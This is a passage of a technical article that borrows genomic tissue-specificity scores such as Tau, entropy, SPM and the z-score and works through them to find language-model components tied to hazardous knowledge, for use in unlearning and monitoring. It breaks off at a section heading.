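# Choosing specificity metrics for locating capability-specific components in neural networks

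## From tissue-specific genes to capability-specific components

A specificity metric scores how concentrated the activity of one part of a system is in a single condition out of several. Biologists have used such metrics for about two decades to find genes that are active mainly in one tissue, such as the liver or the testis. Similarly, neural network researchers now want to find the few parts, among the many in a large language model, that respond to one kind of text (biology that could help someone build a weapon, for example) and to little else. If they could find these parts reliably, they might be able to remove the dangerous knowledge without damaging the rest of the model, or monitor the parts while the model runs and raise an alarm when they become active.

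Finding tissue-specific genes and finding capability-specific components both start from the same kind of table. Each row is a gene or a *component* of a network, meaning any part that a researcher can score separately. Each column is a *group*, which is a tissue in genomics and a collection of texts (a corpus) for a language model. Each entry is the *response*, which is how strongly or how often that gene or component is active in that group. A *specificity score* reduces a row to a number that is high when the response is concentrated in one or a few columns and low when it is spread evenly over all of them. In *A benchmark of gene expression tissue-specificity metrics*, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016) compared nine such scores on human and mouse genes, and remarked that biologists had mostly chosen a score without much explanation.

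### Genes and tissues

Almost every cell in a body carries the same genome. Cells differ because they use different genes, and to use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA. Gene expression is roughly the amount of that copying. Laboratories estimate it by sequencing the RNA in a tissue sample and counting how many copies come from each gene, often per million copies in total. For example, *Gene specificity landscapes for comparative transcriptomic analysis* (Bot and Davila-Velderrain, 2026) uses expression data for 18,848 human genes across 50 tissues.

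Housekeeping genes do jobs that every cell needs, such as building proteins or producing energy. Definitions vary in strictness, but they share the assumption that every cell type expresses the gene. The Human Protein Atlas' *The housekeeping proteome*, part of a public catalogue of where human genes are active, counts 8,899 protein-coding genes with at least one copy per million in all the tissues analysed. Tissue-specific genes are at the other end of the range. One example is *SPO11*, which the testis needs to reshuffle chromosomes before sperm form.

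Many genes fit neither description. The Human Protein Atlas' *The Human Tissue Specific Proteome* sorts 20,162 genes into grades. It lists 3,150 as "tissue enriched", meaning that their expression is at least four times higher in one tissue than in any other. Another 1,583 have elevated expression in a group of tissues, 6,197 are elevated only relative to the average tissue, and 8,194 have low specificity. These grades depend on chosen cut-offs, and Bot and Davila-Velderrain show that the choice can greatly change how many genes look specific. If any trace of RNA counts as expression, most genes appear in every tissue and hardly any look specific. With a cut-off of one, two or three copies per million, the same data produce a large class of apparently specific genes.

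### Neurons, features and experts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer outputs one number per token, called its activation. Neurons don't work well as rows of the table because many of them are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so several concepts share the same neurons. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) adopts this explanation.

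A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this sharing. Researchers train this second network to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few active units from a long list, hoping that each unit, called an *SAE feature*, will match a single concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates SAEs with between about 4,000 and a million features.

Mixture-of-experts models also have a coarser unit, the *expert*. Each layer holds a set of these parallel sub-networks, typically between 8 and 128, and a small router sends each token to only a few.

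The value in each cell of the table depends on what the row represents. For an expert, a count is enough. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark of expert specialisation, counts the tokens from a domain's texts that the router sends to each expert. For an SAE feature, Karvonen and colleagues use how often it activates. Raw activation is not enough for a neuron inside an expert, because the neuron matters little if the router gives its expert a small weight or if the neuron's output connections are weak. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore multiply the activation by the router's weight, square the product, sum over all tokens, take the square root and scale the result by the size of the output connections.

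Their experiment effectively produces a response table. It covers six mixture-of-experts models and nine groups of text, drawn from chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with 128 documents in each group. They split each group in half and took the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while two different groups shared 15–24%. Random picks would share about 6%. The neurons' responses therefore differ between groups of text, and the difference persists when the documents change, which is the minimum needed for a specificity score to be meaningful.

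### Unlearning and monitoring

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. Unlearning methods usually need two bodies of text: a *forget set*, which represents what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, on which its behaviour should not change.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a total cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be hazardous, so the test uses questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms part of the dangerous kind as a proxy. A model that scores near 25%,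 the level of guessing, probably lacks what a malicious user would need. A high score is less informative, because the model may know the separate facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

Li and colleagues also released forget sets (research papers for biology, GitHub documents for cybersecurity) and an unlearning method called RMU. RMU pushes the model's activations on the forget set towards a random direction while keeping its activations on the retain set close to their original values. On the model Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by only one point, to 57.1%. Within MMLU, though, the losses were concentrated in virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the targets. The retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues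 had also prepared retain sets of ordinary biology and computing texts, but found that RMU worked better when the forget and retain sets had clearly different content. They concede that RMU with WikiText cannot precisely separate what to remove from what to keep.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still pair the WMDP texts with WikiText. Atil and colleagues also cite earlier work in which targeted retraining recovered the supposedly lost knowledge.

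RMU adjusts weights in three neighbouring layers without searching for components. Researchers try to locate components in the hope that changing less of the network will do less damage. Karvonen and colleagues test a version of this. They pick SAE features by comparing how often each one activates on the WMDP biology texts and on WikiText, then force the chosen features to negative values whenever they activate. The table below uses invented numbers to show what can go wrong. Each cell gives the share of tokens on which the component is active, and the *hazard corpus* is the text that represents the knowledge to be located.

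| Component | Hazard corpus | General virology | Wikipedia | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 41% | 39% | 36% |
| B | 12% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| C | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Component A is like a housekeeping gene, active across all the corpora. B responds to any virology text, and C is the component the search is meant to find. Without the virology column, B and C would both look specific to the hazard corpus, and B has the stronger response. But switching B off would also impair the model on harmless virology. The general virology text is a *near-neighbour corpus*, meaning harmless text close in subject to the hazard corpus. A comparison with Wikipedia alone doesn't include one.

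The other use is *monitoring*, which leaves the model unchanged and treats the component's activity as a warning signal. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) explores something close to this with Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. The paper averages each of 32,768 SAE features over stretches of DNA and looks for features that are consistently more active in the stretches of biosecurity concern. It selects the features and displays the results on the same data, so it describes them only as candidate associations. Monitoring has weaker requirements than unlearning, because a feature that merely accompanies hazardous text could still be a useful warning signal, even though removing it might leave the knowledge untouched.

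### How far the analogy holds

Tables in both fields usually have far more rows than columns. A genomics table has about twenty thousand rows, one per gene, and a few dozen columns, one per tissue. An SAE table has thousands to a million rows, one per feature, and often just two columns. Experts are the exception, since a layer may have only a few dozen of them.

It also seems true of both tables that most rows are unspecific, though I would put it less firmly than people tend to.

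The number of genes that count as specific depends on how the body is divided. By tissue, the Human Protein Atlas classifies 8,194 genes as having low specificity and only 3,150 as clearly belonging to one tissue. By cell type, its page *The Tissue and Cell Specific Proteome* lists 17,294 genes with elevated expression in at least one type, up from 15,720 in an earlier version. The evidence for networks is thinner. Zhou and colleagues select the top 6.25% of a layer's neurons for each of nine groups, so at least 44% fall outside every top set regardless of the model. The overlap between the sets is more informative, since on average only 28–40% of the neurons in a group's top set belonged to that group alone. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) similarly distinguishes neurons that matter for all the languages compared from neurons that matter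 for just one. These resemble housekeeping and tissue-specific genes, but this is an analogy, and the paper does not rely on it.

Gene expression is never negative, and the genomic scores need positive values. Neurons can have negative activations, and these may carry meaning. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons by sign, and one of the entries that best separate Arabic from other languages is the negative side of a neuron. Negative responses can make a genomic score give invalid results. Tau, for example, should run from 0 to 1, but it is 1.5 for responses of −1, −1 and 2. Squaring the responses, as Zhou and colleagues do, avoids this but merges the two signs, which may stand for different things. Standard SAE features don't have this problem because they are never negative.

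Specificity scores also depend on which tissues or corpora are compared. In genomics, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi found that leaving out the testis, or including many parts of the brain, biases the scores. The problem is harder to avoid with corpora because researchers decide what goes into them, and two corpora meant to differ in subject usually differ in style and layout too. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice and free-text material within the same content or language category, the top neurons overlapped by only 35%, against 61–67% within a single format. A component that looks specific to hazardous biology could therefore be specific to the prose of research papers instead.

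Rows are harder to define for neural networks than for tissues. Biologists largely agree on the list of human genes, but each new SAE yields a new list of features, and even a good feature may miss some of the inputs it should detect. Karvonen and colleagues describe features for words beginning with S that miss an arbitrary 5% of such words because other features have absorbed them. Experts are even more mixed. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 SAE features that best predict when the router will choose a given expert and sorted them by meaning. In two models, these features fell into about 11 clusters on average, compared with one for a single-subject expert and about 17 for random assignment. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports clusters of experts specialised in mathematics in certain layers, with more general experts in others. The two findings can both be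 right, since Zhou and colleagues found that 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons exclusive to a domain, even though those experts also served other domains. This is a reason to use rows smaller than an expert when the goal is to delete a component.

Finally, a component's specific response does not show that the component affects the model's answers, because the response may only reflect activity elsewhere in the network. Testing for an effect requires an intervention such as ablation, which means switching the component off and measuring any loss in performance.

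As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of which genomic specificity score best finds the language model components behind a known body of knowledge, hazardous or not. The closest study is *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which examines networks trained on gene activity in single cells. It computes the mean activation of each SAE feature in 56 cell types, producing a table of features by cell types. But it uses a standard significance test to look for enrichment and does not compare specificity scores.

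Applying the genomic comparisons to language models is therefore largely an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others. A formula gives the same score for the same row of numbers whether the row is a gene or a neuron, so results that follow from the arithmetic alone carry over. Results that depend on how gene expression is distributed may not, because activations may be distributed differently. For example, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi took logarithms of their data because expression values are roughly log-normal, and without that step every score shifted towards greater specificity.

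## How the specificity scores are calculated

One invented component, a single row of the response table, is enough to compare the formulas for specificity scores. These are its mean responses to six corpora:

| Hazard corpus | General virology | General biology | Chemistry | Code | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The responses add up to 16, and half of that comes from the hazard corpus. The component responds twice as strongly to hazardous text as to harmless virology, but it also responds at least weakly to everything except fiction, so it isn't obvious whether to call it specific. The published formulas give it values between 0.20 and 0.94 on scales that nominally run from 0 to 1.

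Below, n is the number of groups (here 6), x is the response in one group, T is the total response (16) and M is the largest response (8). A group's share, p, is its response divided by the total, so the hazard corpus has a share of 0.5.

Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi divide their nine scores into two kinds. Counts, Tau, Gini, TSI and entropy summarise a whole row in one number. The z-score, SPM, EE and PEM give a separate number for every tissue. To compare all nine, they took each gene's highest value across the tissues for these four. The Jensen-Shannon score, which was not among the nine, also gives a separate number for every tissue.

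This difference matters when a search has a particular target. A score for the whole row doesn't depend on column order, so a component with a response of 8 to fiction and 0 to the hazard corpus could get the same Tau as the one above. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi suggest pairing Tau with the tissue where the gene's expression is highest. In a language model, the equivalent is to keep only the components whose strongest response is to the hazard corpus.

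### One number for the whole row

Counts is the simplest score. If k is the number of groups in which the component is active, then

Counts = (n − k) / (n − 1)

This score is 0 for a component active in every group and 1 for a component active in only one. It requires a cut-off for "active", and the result can depend on whether a response equal to the cut-off counts. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi treat values below 1 as not expressed, so a response of exactly 1 counts as active. The example component is then active in five groups and scores 0.20. *Tissue-specificity metrics*, the documentation for tspex, a software package that computes twelve such scores, requires the response to exceed the cut-off. By that rule, the component is active in only three groups and scores 0.60.

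Counts also doesn't account for how strong a response is above the cut-off. *Promoter features related to tissue specificity as measured by Shannon entropy* (Schug, Schuller and colleagues, 2005) describes a gene, glycoprotein 2, that measures 34,183 units in the pancreas and between 250 and 1,000 in every other tissue examined. With any cut-off below 250, Counts would give it 0, the score of a housekeeping gene.

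Tau uses the sizes of the responses. Yanai, Benjamin and colleagues (2005), in *Genome-wide midrange transcription profiles reveal expression level relationships in human tissue specification*, introduced it because they suspected that genes between the two extremes carried important information, and a division into housekeeping and single-tissue genes would miss them. The formula is

Tau = Σ(1 − x/M) / (n − 1)

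Dividing every response by the largest one gives 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 and 0. Subtracting each of these from 1 gives 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.875 and 1, which add up to 4. Dividing that sum by 5, the number of groups other than the strongest, gives a Tau of 0.80. This means the other groups' responses are on average 80% lower than the largest.

A small example like this is useful for checking a printed formula. *Circadian-driven tissue specificity is constrained under caloric restricted feeding conditions* prints Tau with the sum of the squared responses in the denominator instead of n − 1, which would give the example component a score of about 0.05.

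TSI, the tissue specificity index, is just the largest share:

TSI = M / T

In this example, the score is 8/16, or 0.50. tspex classes it as a score for each group, since any group's share can be calculated, not only the largest. The largest share has a minimum of 1/n, which occurs when the response is spread evenly across the n groups. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi list the minimum as 0, which is nearly right for 27 tissues (0.04) but not for six corpora (0.17) or two (0.50).

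Tau and TSI look like different measurements, but each can be calculated from the other:

Tau = (n − 1/TSI) / (n − 1)

Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi observed that genes with a Tau between 0.85 and 0.95 had a TSI between 0.2 and 0.43. Putting 27 tissues into this equation gives the same range, so the pattern follows from the definitions and would appear in any data with 27 groups. The equation also means that Tau and TSI always rank components in the same order when calculated on the same groups, so a researcher who keeps the top 100 components will get the same 100 from either metric.

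The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of income. With the responses sorted from smallest to largest and i as the position in that order,

Gini = Σ(2i − n − 1)x / (nT)

This gives 0.52 for the example. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) raises the maximum from (n − 1)/n to 1 and the example's score to 0.625. The rescaled score is the sum of the absolute differences between all pairs of groups, divided by what that sum would be if the whole response were in a single group. In the example, six groups form 15 pairs, whose differences add up to 50. They would add up to 80 if the whole response of 16 were in one group, and 50/80 is 0.625. Unlike Tau, Gini therefore depends on how the weaker groups compare with one another.

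Shannon entropy, which Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi label Hg, measures how widely the response is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when the response is confined to one group and log₂ n when the response is spread evenly over n groups, so low values mean high specificity. A group with no response adds nothing. The shares in the example are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 and 0, which gives 1.875 bits. Dividing the entropy by log₂ n and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score that rises with specificity. With six groups the maximum entropy is 2.585 bits, so the rescaled score for the example is about 0.27.

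The score is this low, even though half the component's response is to one corpus, because the response is not very concentrated overall. Its entropy of 1.875 bits equals that of a response spread evenly over about 3.7 of the six groups (2 to the power 1.875). The weak responses to chemistry and code together add half a bit to the entropy, as much as the hazard corpus does.

A high baseline also keeps entropy close to its maximum. In *ROKU*, Kadota, Ye and colleagues (2006) compare two genes measured in 36 tissues. One was clearly elevated in the testis and the other was unspecific, but their entropies were almost equal, at 4.235 and 4.228 bits. Their method first subtracts a robust average of the row (one that extreme values hardly affect), takes absolute values and then calculates the entropy. This lowered the testis gene's entropy to 1.950 bits and raised the other's to 4.729.

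ROKU treats unusually low responses in the same way as unusually high ones. Biologists may want this, since a gene that is silent in just one tissue can be informative, but it would be unhelpful in a search for hazardous knowledge. A component with a response of 0 to fiction and 8 to every other corpus resembles a housekeeping gene, yet it gets the maximum rescaled ROKU score of 1, compared with a Tau of 0.20. For the example component, where the unusual value is a high one, ROKU hardly changes the result (0.28 instead of 0.27).

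### Adding the group to entropy

Entropy indicates that a response is concentrated but not where. Schug and colleagues therefore defined a second quantity, Q, for each gene and tissue:

Q = H − log₂ p

The added term is 0 when the group has the entire response and grows without limit as the group's share approaches 0. A low Q therefore requires both a response concentrated in few groups and a large share in the group of interest. The example component has a Q of 2.875 for the hazard corpus, 3.875 for general virology, 4.875 for general biology, 5.875 for both chemistry and code, and infinity for fiction. A response spread evenly across all six groups would give each a Q of 2 log₂ 6, or 5.17.

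Schug and colleagues added entropy to the score, rather than using the share alone, because they also wanted to find genes that are active in very few tissues, even when the tissue of interest is not the main one. Kadota and colleagues object that the same gene can then rank as specific to two tissues. They point out that two of the top five entries for liver in Schug and colleagues' results were also in the top five for gall bladder, and argue that such genes are specific to the pair, not to either tissue alone.

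This objection is serious for hazardous knowledge. Suppose a component responds at 8 to both the hazard corpus and general virology, and at 0 to everything else. Its entropy is 1 bit and its share in each of the two groups is 0.5, so its Q for the hazard corpus is 2. This lower score ranks it as more specific to the hazard corpus than the example component, which has a Q of 2.875 even though it responds twice as strongly to hazardous text as to virology.

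Q is also noisier than entropy (H). Schug and colleagues resampled repeated measurements and found that the standard deviation of H was below 0.2 bits for 97% of genes, while that of Q was 1 bit or less for 95% of gene-tissue pairs. They suspect Q is noisier because its logarithm magnifies small errors when the share is tiny.

### One number for each group

The Jensen-Shannon score compares the row of shares, p, with an ideal row, q, in which the group of interest has all the response. *An expanded landscape of human long noncoding RNA* builds the comparison from entropy, and the result is

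JS score = 1 − √[H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2]

For the hazard corpus, averaging the original and ideal rows gives 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.03125, 0.03125 and 0, with an entropy of 1.249 bits. The original row has an entropy of 1.875 bits and the ideal row 0, so their mean is 0.9375. The difference is 0.311, and its square root, 0.558, is the distance between the rows. The score is 1 minus this distance, or 0.44. With logarithms to base 2, as in tspex, scores range from 0 to 1. *An expanded landscape of human long noncoding RNA* doesn't give a base for the logarithm, and natural logarithms would give 0.54 here. The groups can also be stages of development instead of tissues, as in *Genome-Wide Chromatin Structure Changes During Caste Differentiation in Honeybees*, which uses the score to find stage-specific genes.

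The formula appears to take the whole row into account, but the contributions of the other groups cancel out. What remains under the square root depends only on the share p of the group of interest:

(1 − p)/2 + (p log₂ p)/2 − ((1 + p)/2) log₂((1 + p)/2)

This expression decreases as the share grows, so the Jensen-Shannon score for the highest group ranks components exactly as TSI does, and therefore as Tau does. An even response also scores above 0, with 0.19 for six groups and 0.44 for two. A completely unspecific component measured on two corpora would therefore score the same as the example component measured on six.

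SPM, the specificity measure, treats the row as an arrow in a space with one dimension per group, and sources disagree on its formula. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2013), in *PaGenBase*, define it as the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the axis of the group of interest:

SPM = x / √(Σx²)

SPM is the response divided by the arrow's length. In the example, the length is √86, or 9.27, so SPM is 0.86 for the hazard corpus. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi instead give the formula as x²/Σx², as does *Circadian-driven tissue specificity is constrained under caloric restricted feeding conditions*. This is the square of the cosine, and it equals 0.74 for the same corpus.

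The cosine is more likely to be the original version. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi take SPM from the database TiSGeD, which Pan and colleagues say their own group built earlier. The values in *PaGenBase* also fit the cosine. The gene *PRM1* has SPM values of 0.66, 0.47 and 0.59 in three samples from the testis, and the squares of these values add up to about 1. tspex also computes the cosine, but its formula is written as x² divided by x times the vector's length, which may be how the two versions became confused.

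Squaring SPM scores keeps components in the same order but changes which ones pass a fixed cut-off. Pan and colleagues call a gene specific if its SPM exceeds 0.9, which is equivalent to 0.81 on the squared scale. A researcher who applies 0.9 to the squared scores will therefore lose every component that scores between 0.81 and 0.9.

Expression enrichment (EE) and the preferential expression measure (PEM) need more than one row. Both compare the observed response with the response one would expect if the component had no preference. Write s for the summed response of all components in a group and S for the sum of s over all groups. Then

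EE = x / (T × s/S)

PEM = log₁₀ EE

If all six corpora produce equal activity overall, the expected response of the example component is 16/6, or 2.67. Its EE for the hazard corpus is 3 and its PEM is 0.48. If the hazard corpus instead makes components more active in general and accounts for a third of all activity in the table, the expected response doubles to 5.33, EE falls to 1.5 and PEM falls to 0.18. None of the other formulas here corrects for a corpus's overall activity.

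*Congruence of tissue expression profiles from Gene Expression Atlas, SAGEmap and TissueInfo* (Huminiecki, Lloyd and Wolfe, 2003) introduced PEM for counts of short RNA tags. PEM is the base-10 logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected count. One tag, from the gene for carbonic anhydrase XI, occurred 132 times across all the normal tissues. Brain supplied 326,481 of the 1,077,231 tags in the collection, so about 40 of the 132 were expected to come from brain. The actual number was 124, which gives a PEM of log₁₀(124/40) = 0.49. PEM is 0 when the response is as expected and negative when it is lower. In the example, if total activity is equal in all corpora, code has a PEM of −0.43, and fiction has no finite value because its response is 0 and the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

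PEM refers to several formulas. For continuous measurements, Huminiecki and colleagues divide by the gene's mean across tissues, which ignores differences in overall activity. Russ and Futschik (2010), in *Comparison and consolidation of microarray data sets of human tissue expression*, use the same ratio with a logarithm to base 2. *A simple metric of promoter architecture robustly predicts expression breadth* uses the ratio without a logarithm. The same response to the hazard corpus would have a PEM of 0.48, 1.58 or 3 under these three formulas, respectively.

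### The ceiling on the z-score

The z-score is the distance of a group from the mean of the row, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The example has a mean of 2.67 and a sample standard deviation of 2.94, so z for the hazard corpus is 1.81. With six corpora, no component can reach a z-score of 3, which is a natural threshold for an unusual value in many fields. TissGDB, a database of tissue-specific genes, tested thresholds from 1 to 4 on data from 32 tissues and chose 3.

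To see why, suppose the strongest group lies a distance d above the mean. Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the other n − 1 groups must together lie d below it. The standard deviation is smallest when they share this equally, each lying d/(n − 1) below the mean. The squared deviations then add up to d² + d²/(n − 1), which equals d²n/(n − 1). The sample standard deviation divides this by n − 1 and takes the square root, which gives d√n/(n − 1). Dividing d by that leaves

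largest possible z = (n − 1) / √n

The limit is 0.71 for two groups, 2.04 for six, 2.85 for ten and 3.02 for eleven, so no component can pass a cut-off of 3 with fewer than 11 groups, however specific it is. In a table like that of Zhou and colleagues, which has nine groups of text, the limit is 2.67 and no component would pass. For TissGDB's 32 tissues the limit is 5.48, so a score of 3 is attainable.

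Even a small difference between groups can produce the maximum z. A component with responses of 8, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7 reaches 2.04, the maximum for six groups, because the other five responses are equal. Its Tau is only 0.125. With just two groups, any unequal pair of responses gives the higher group a z of 0.71, so z can't rank components when comparing a hazard corpus with Wikipedia.

One way to avoid the ceiling is to calculate the mean and standard deviation without the hazard corpus. In the example, the other five groups have a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.52, so the hazard corpus is 4.2 standard deviations above their mean. However, this modified score becomes erratic when there are few other groups or their values are nearly equal.

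### Why one row gets such different numbers

The table below compares the example component with the one that responds equally to the hazard corpus and virology. EE and PEM assume equal overall activity in all corpora, and Counts treats a response of 1 as active. The columns for an even response and a single-group response show the ends of each scale.

| Score | Even response | One group only | 8, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0 | 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
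|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Tau | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gini, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| TSI | 0.17 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.19 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| SPM (cosine) | 0.41 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| EE | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| PEM | 0 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| z-score | undefined | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.29 |

The scores differ partly because the metrics use different scales. Tau, TSI and Jensen-Shannon all depend on the strongest group's share of the response, and so do EE and PEM when overall activity is equal across groups. Here, half the response is in one corpus, which gives scores of 0.80 for Tau, 0.50 for TSI, 0.44 for Jensen-Shannon, 3 for EE and 0.48 for PEM.

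The remaining disagreement comes from different definitions of specificity. The second component scores as more specific than the first on counts, Gini and entropy because fewer groups share its response. It scores as less specific on SPM and z because it responds to harmless virology as strongly as to the hazard corpus, which also makes it the worse target for unlearning. Tau doesn't distinguish the two components, but directly comparing the response to the hazard corpus with the strongest response to any other group does. Both components would still fail the Human Protein Atlas' fourfold rule for "tissue enriched" genes.

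### Choosing a cut-off

The scores have different scales, so the same cut-off means different things on each. At 0.7, the example component would pass on Tau and SPM but fail on Gini, TSI, entropy and Jensen-Shannon. Rescaling to a common range doesn't solve the problem. The z-score, for example, is rescaled in two ways. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi divide it by its ceiling, which gives the example component 0.89, while tspex maps the whole range from the negative to the positive ceiling onto 0 to 1, which gives 0.94 and puts an average group at 0.5. For EE and PEM, Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi divide by the largest value, so one extreme component can lower the rescaled scores of all the others.

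They nevertheless applied a cut-off of 0.8 to every rescaled score when they compared which genes each score identified as specific. With 27 tissues, a TSI of 0.8 corresponds to a Tau of 0.99, and a Tau of 0.8 corresponds to a TSI of 0.16. Any gene that passes on TSI therefore also passes on Tau, and many more will pass on Tau alone. This difference between TSI and Tau comes from the cut-off and would disappear if each score selected the same number of genes.

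A cut-off chosen for one table may not suit another, even if both use the same score. If four corpora unrelated to biology are added and the example component responds to none of them, its Tau rises from 0.80 to 0.89, rescaled Gini from 0.625 to 0.79 and rescaled entropy from 0.27 to 0.44. TSI, SPM and Jensen-Shannon stay the same. Adding irrelevant text can thus make a component look more specific without adding evidence about the comparison that matters, which is the one with general virology. EE also depends on the number of groups. *TiGER* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2008) reports an enrichment above 13 for the eye gene *RPE65* in 30 tissues, but with six equally active corpora the maximum is 6.

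Ranking avoids some of these difficulties. *Circadian-driven tissue specificity is constrained under caloric restricted feeding conditions* takes the top 10% of genes by SPM, and this ranking gives the same list for either version of the formula. But there is always a top 10%, even if no component is specific.

Another approach is to work out what scores would occur by chance. Schug and colleagues modelled genes with no tissue preference, allowing for measurement error and moderate random variation between tissues. In 27 human tissues, where the maximum entropy is 4.75 bits, 0.5% of such genes would have an entropy below 4.52 bits. 67% of real genes did, and the figure rose to 87% when the model allowed half as much variation. But a gene expressed equally in about 23 of the 27 tissues would also have an entropy of 4.52 bits, so a test like this can show that a response is uneven, which is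 a much weaker claim than that it is specific.

Russ and Futschik estimated chance levels for PEM without such a model, by repeatedly shuffling the samples' tissue labels and recalculating the scores. The same method should work for a language model if documents are shuffled between corpora, but it would only test whether the corpora differ, not whether they differ in hazardous content.

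## How nine scores fared in the genomic benchmark

Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi had no list of genes with known specificity, so they tested their nine scores indirectly. They checked whether each score stays stable when most tissues are missing, whether it agrees between humans and mice, and whether it is high for genes whose function is specific to one organ. They concluded that Tau is the best score overall, that Gini performs similarly, and that Counts does well with a suitable threshold. However, much of Tau's lead comes from how its values spread between 0 and 1 rather than from how it ranks the genes.

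The main data came from RNA sequencing of 27 human tissues, covering 18,754 genes, and of 22 mouse tissues. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi averaged the repeated samples from each tissue and dropped any gene that no tissue expressed. On all nine rescaled scores, most genes were near one end of the scale. The great majority were near 0 on most scores, but more genes had intermediate or high values on Tau.

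### Five tissues instead of 27

Many experiments cover only a few tissues, so a useful score should change little when it is calculated from fewer tissues. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi drew 1,000 random sets of five human tissues, recalculated every score on each set, and correlated the results with the scores from all 27 tissues. A correlation of 1 would mean that the five-tissue and 27-tissue scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line.

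| Mean correlation with the 27-tissue score | Scores |
|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | Tau, Gini, Counts, PEM, entropy |
| Between 0 and 0.2 | TSI, SPM, EE |
| Negative | z-score |

Even in the top row, a correlation of 0.4 means that the five-tissue score accounts for only 16% of the variation in the full score. The mouse data showed the same pattern with weaker correlations. Tau, Gini and Counts had average correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 on human data from microarrays, an older way of measuring expression. With 16 tissues instead of five, all the correlations were high, although the z-score again had the lowest.

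Tau and TSI always rank genes in the same order when calculated on the same tissues. So do PEM and EE, since PEM is the logarithm of EE. A rank correlation would have given both scores in each pair the same result, so the gaps between them must come from the shapes of their scales. Across 27 tissues, a rise in Tau from 0 to 0.9 moves TSI only from 0.04 to 0.28, which leaves about three-quarters of TSI's range to genes with a Tau above 0.9. Those few genes probably have the most influence on TSI's correlation, and their scores can change the most when their main tissue is missing. This test is no reason to prefer Tau to TSI, or PEM to EE, for ranking components and keeping the top of the list.

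A more basic problem with the z-score is that its maximum falls from 5.00 with 27 tissues to 1.79 with five. A gene with almost even expression can reach the lower maximum as easily as a gene expressed in only one tissue. Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi advise against using the z-score with few tissues.

The correlations also depend on which tissues are chosen. All the unusually high correlations came from sets that included the testis, which has more specific genes than any other tissue. A random set of five tissues omits it about 80% of the time. Even among sets of 21 to 26 tissues, the outliers with a Tau correlation below 0.8 all lacked the testis. A gene active only in the testis has a Tau of 1 in the full data. Without the testis, its score depends on any faint expression elsewhere, and if there is none, Tau is undefined.

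A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by scoring its components on a few dozen corpora, then on random sets of five, and comparing the rankings. The testis effect suggests one way a search for hazard-specific components could go wrong. Suppose a component has a response of 50 to Chinese text, 1 to the hazard corpus (perhaps because its papers cite Chinese authors) and 0 to everything else. If the table includes a Chinese corpus, the component is clearly specific to Chinese. Without that corpus, its Tau is 1 and its strongest response is to the hazard corpus, so it tops the list of candidates. The search therefore needs corpora for any kind of text likely to have many components of its own, even text unrelated to the hazard.

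Zhou and colleagues ran an easier test, in which they kept the groups of text the same and changed only the documents. They selected the neurons that scored at least twice as high on one of their nine groups as on any other, which were 10–24% of all neurons, depending on the model. On new documents, 15–25% of these selected neurons had a different top group, which is a lot if the aim is to delete them.

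### The same genes in mice
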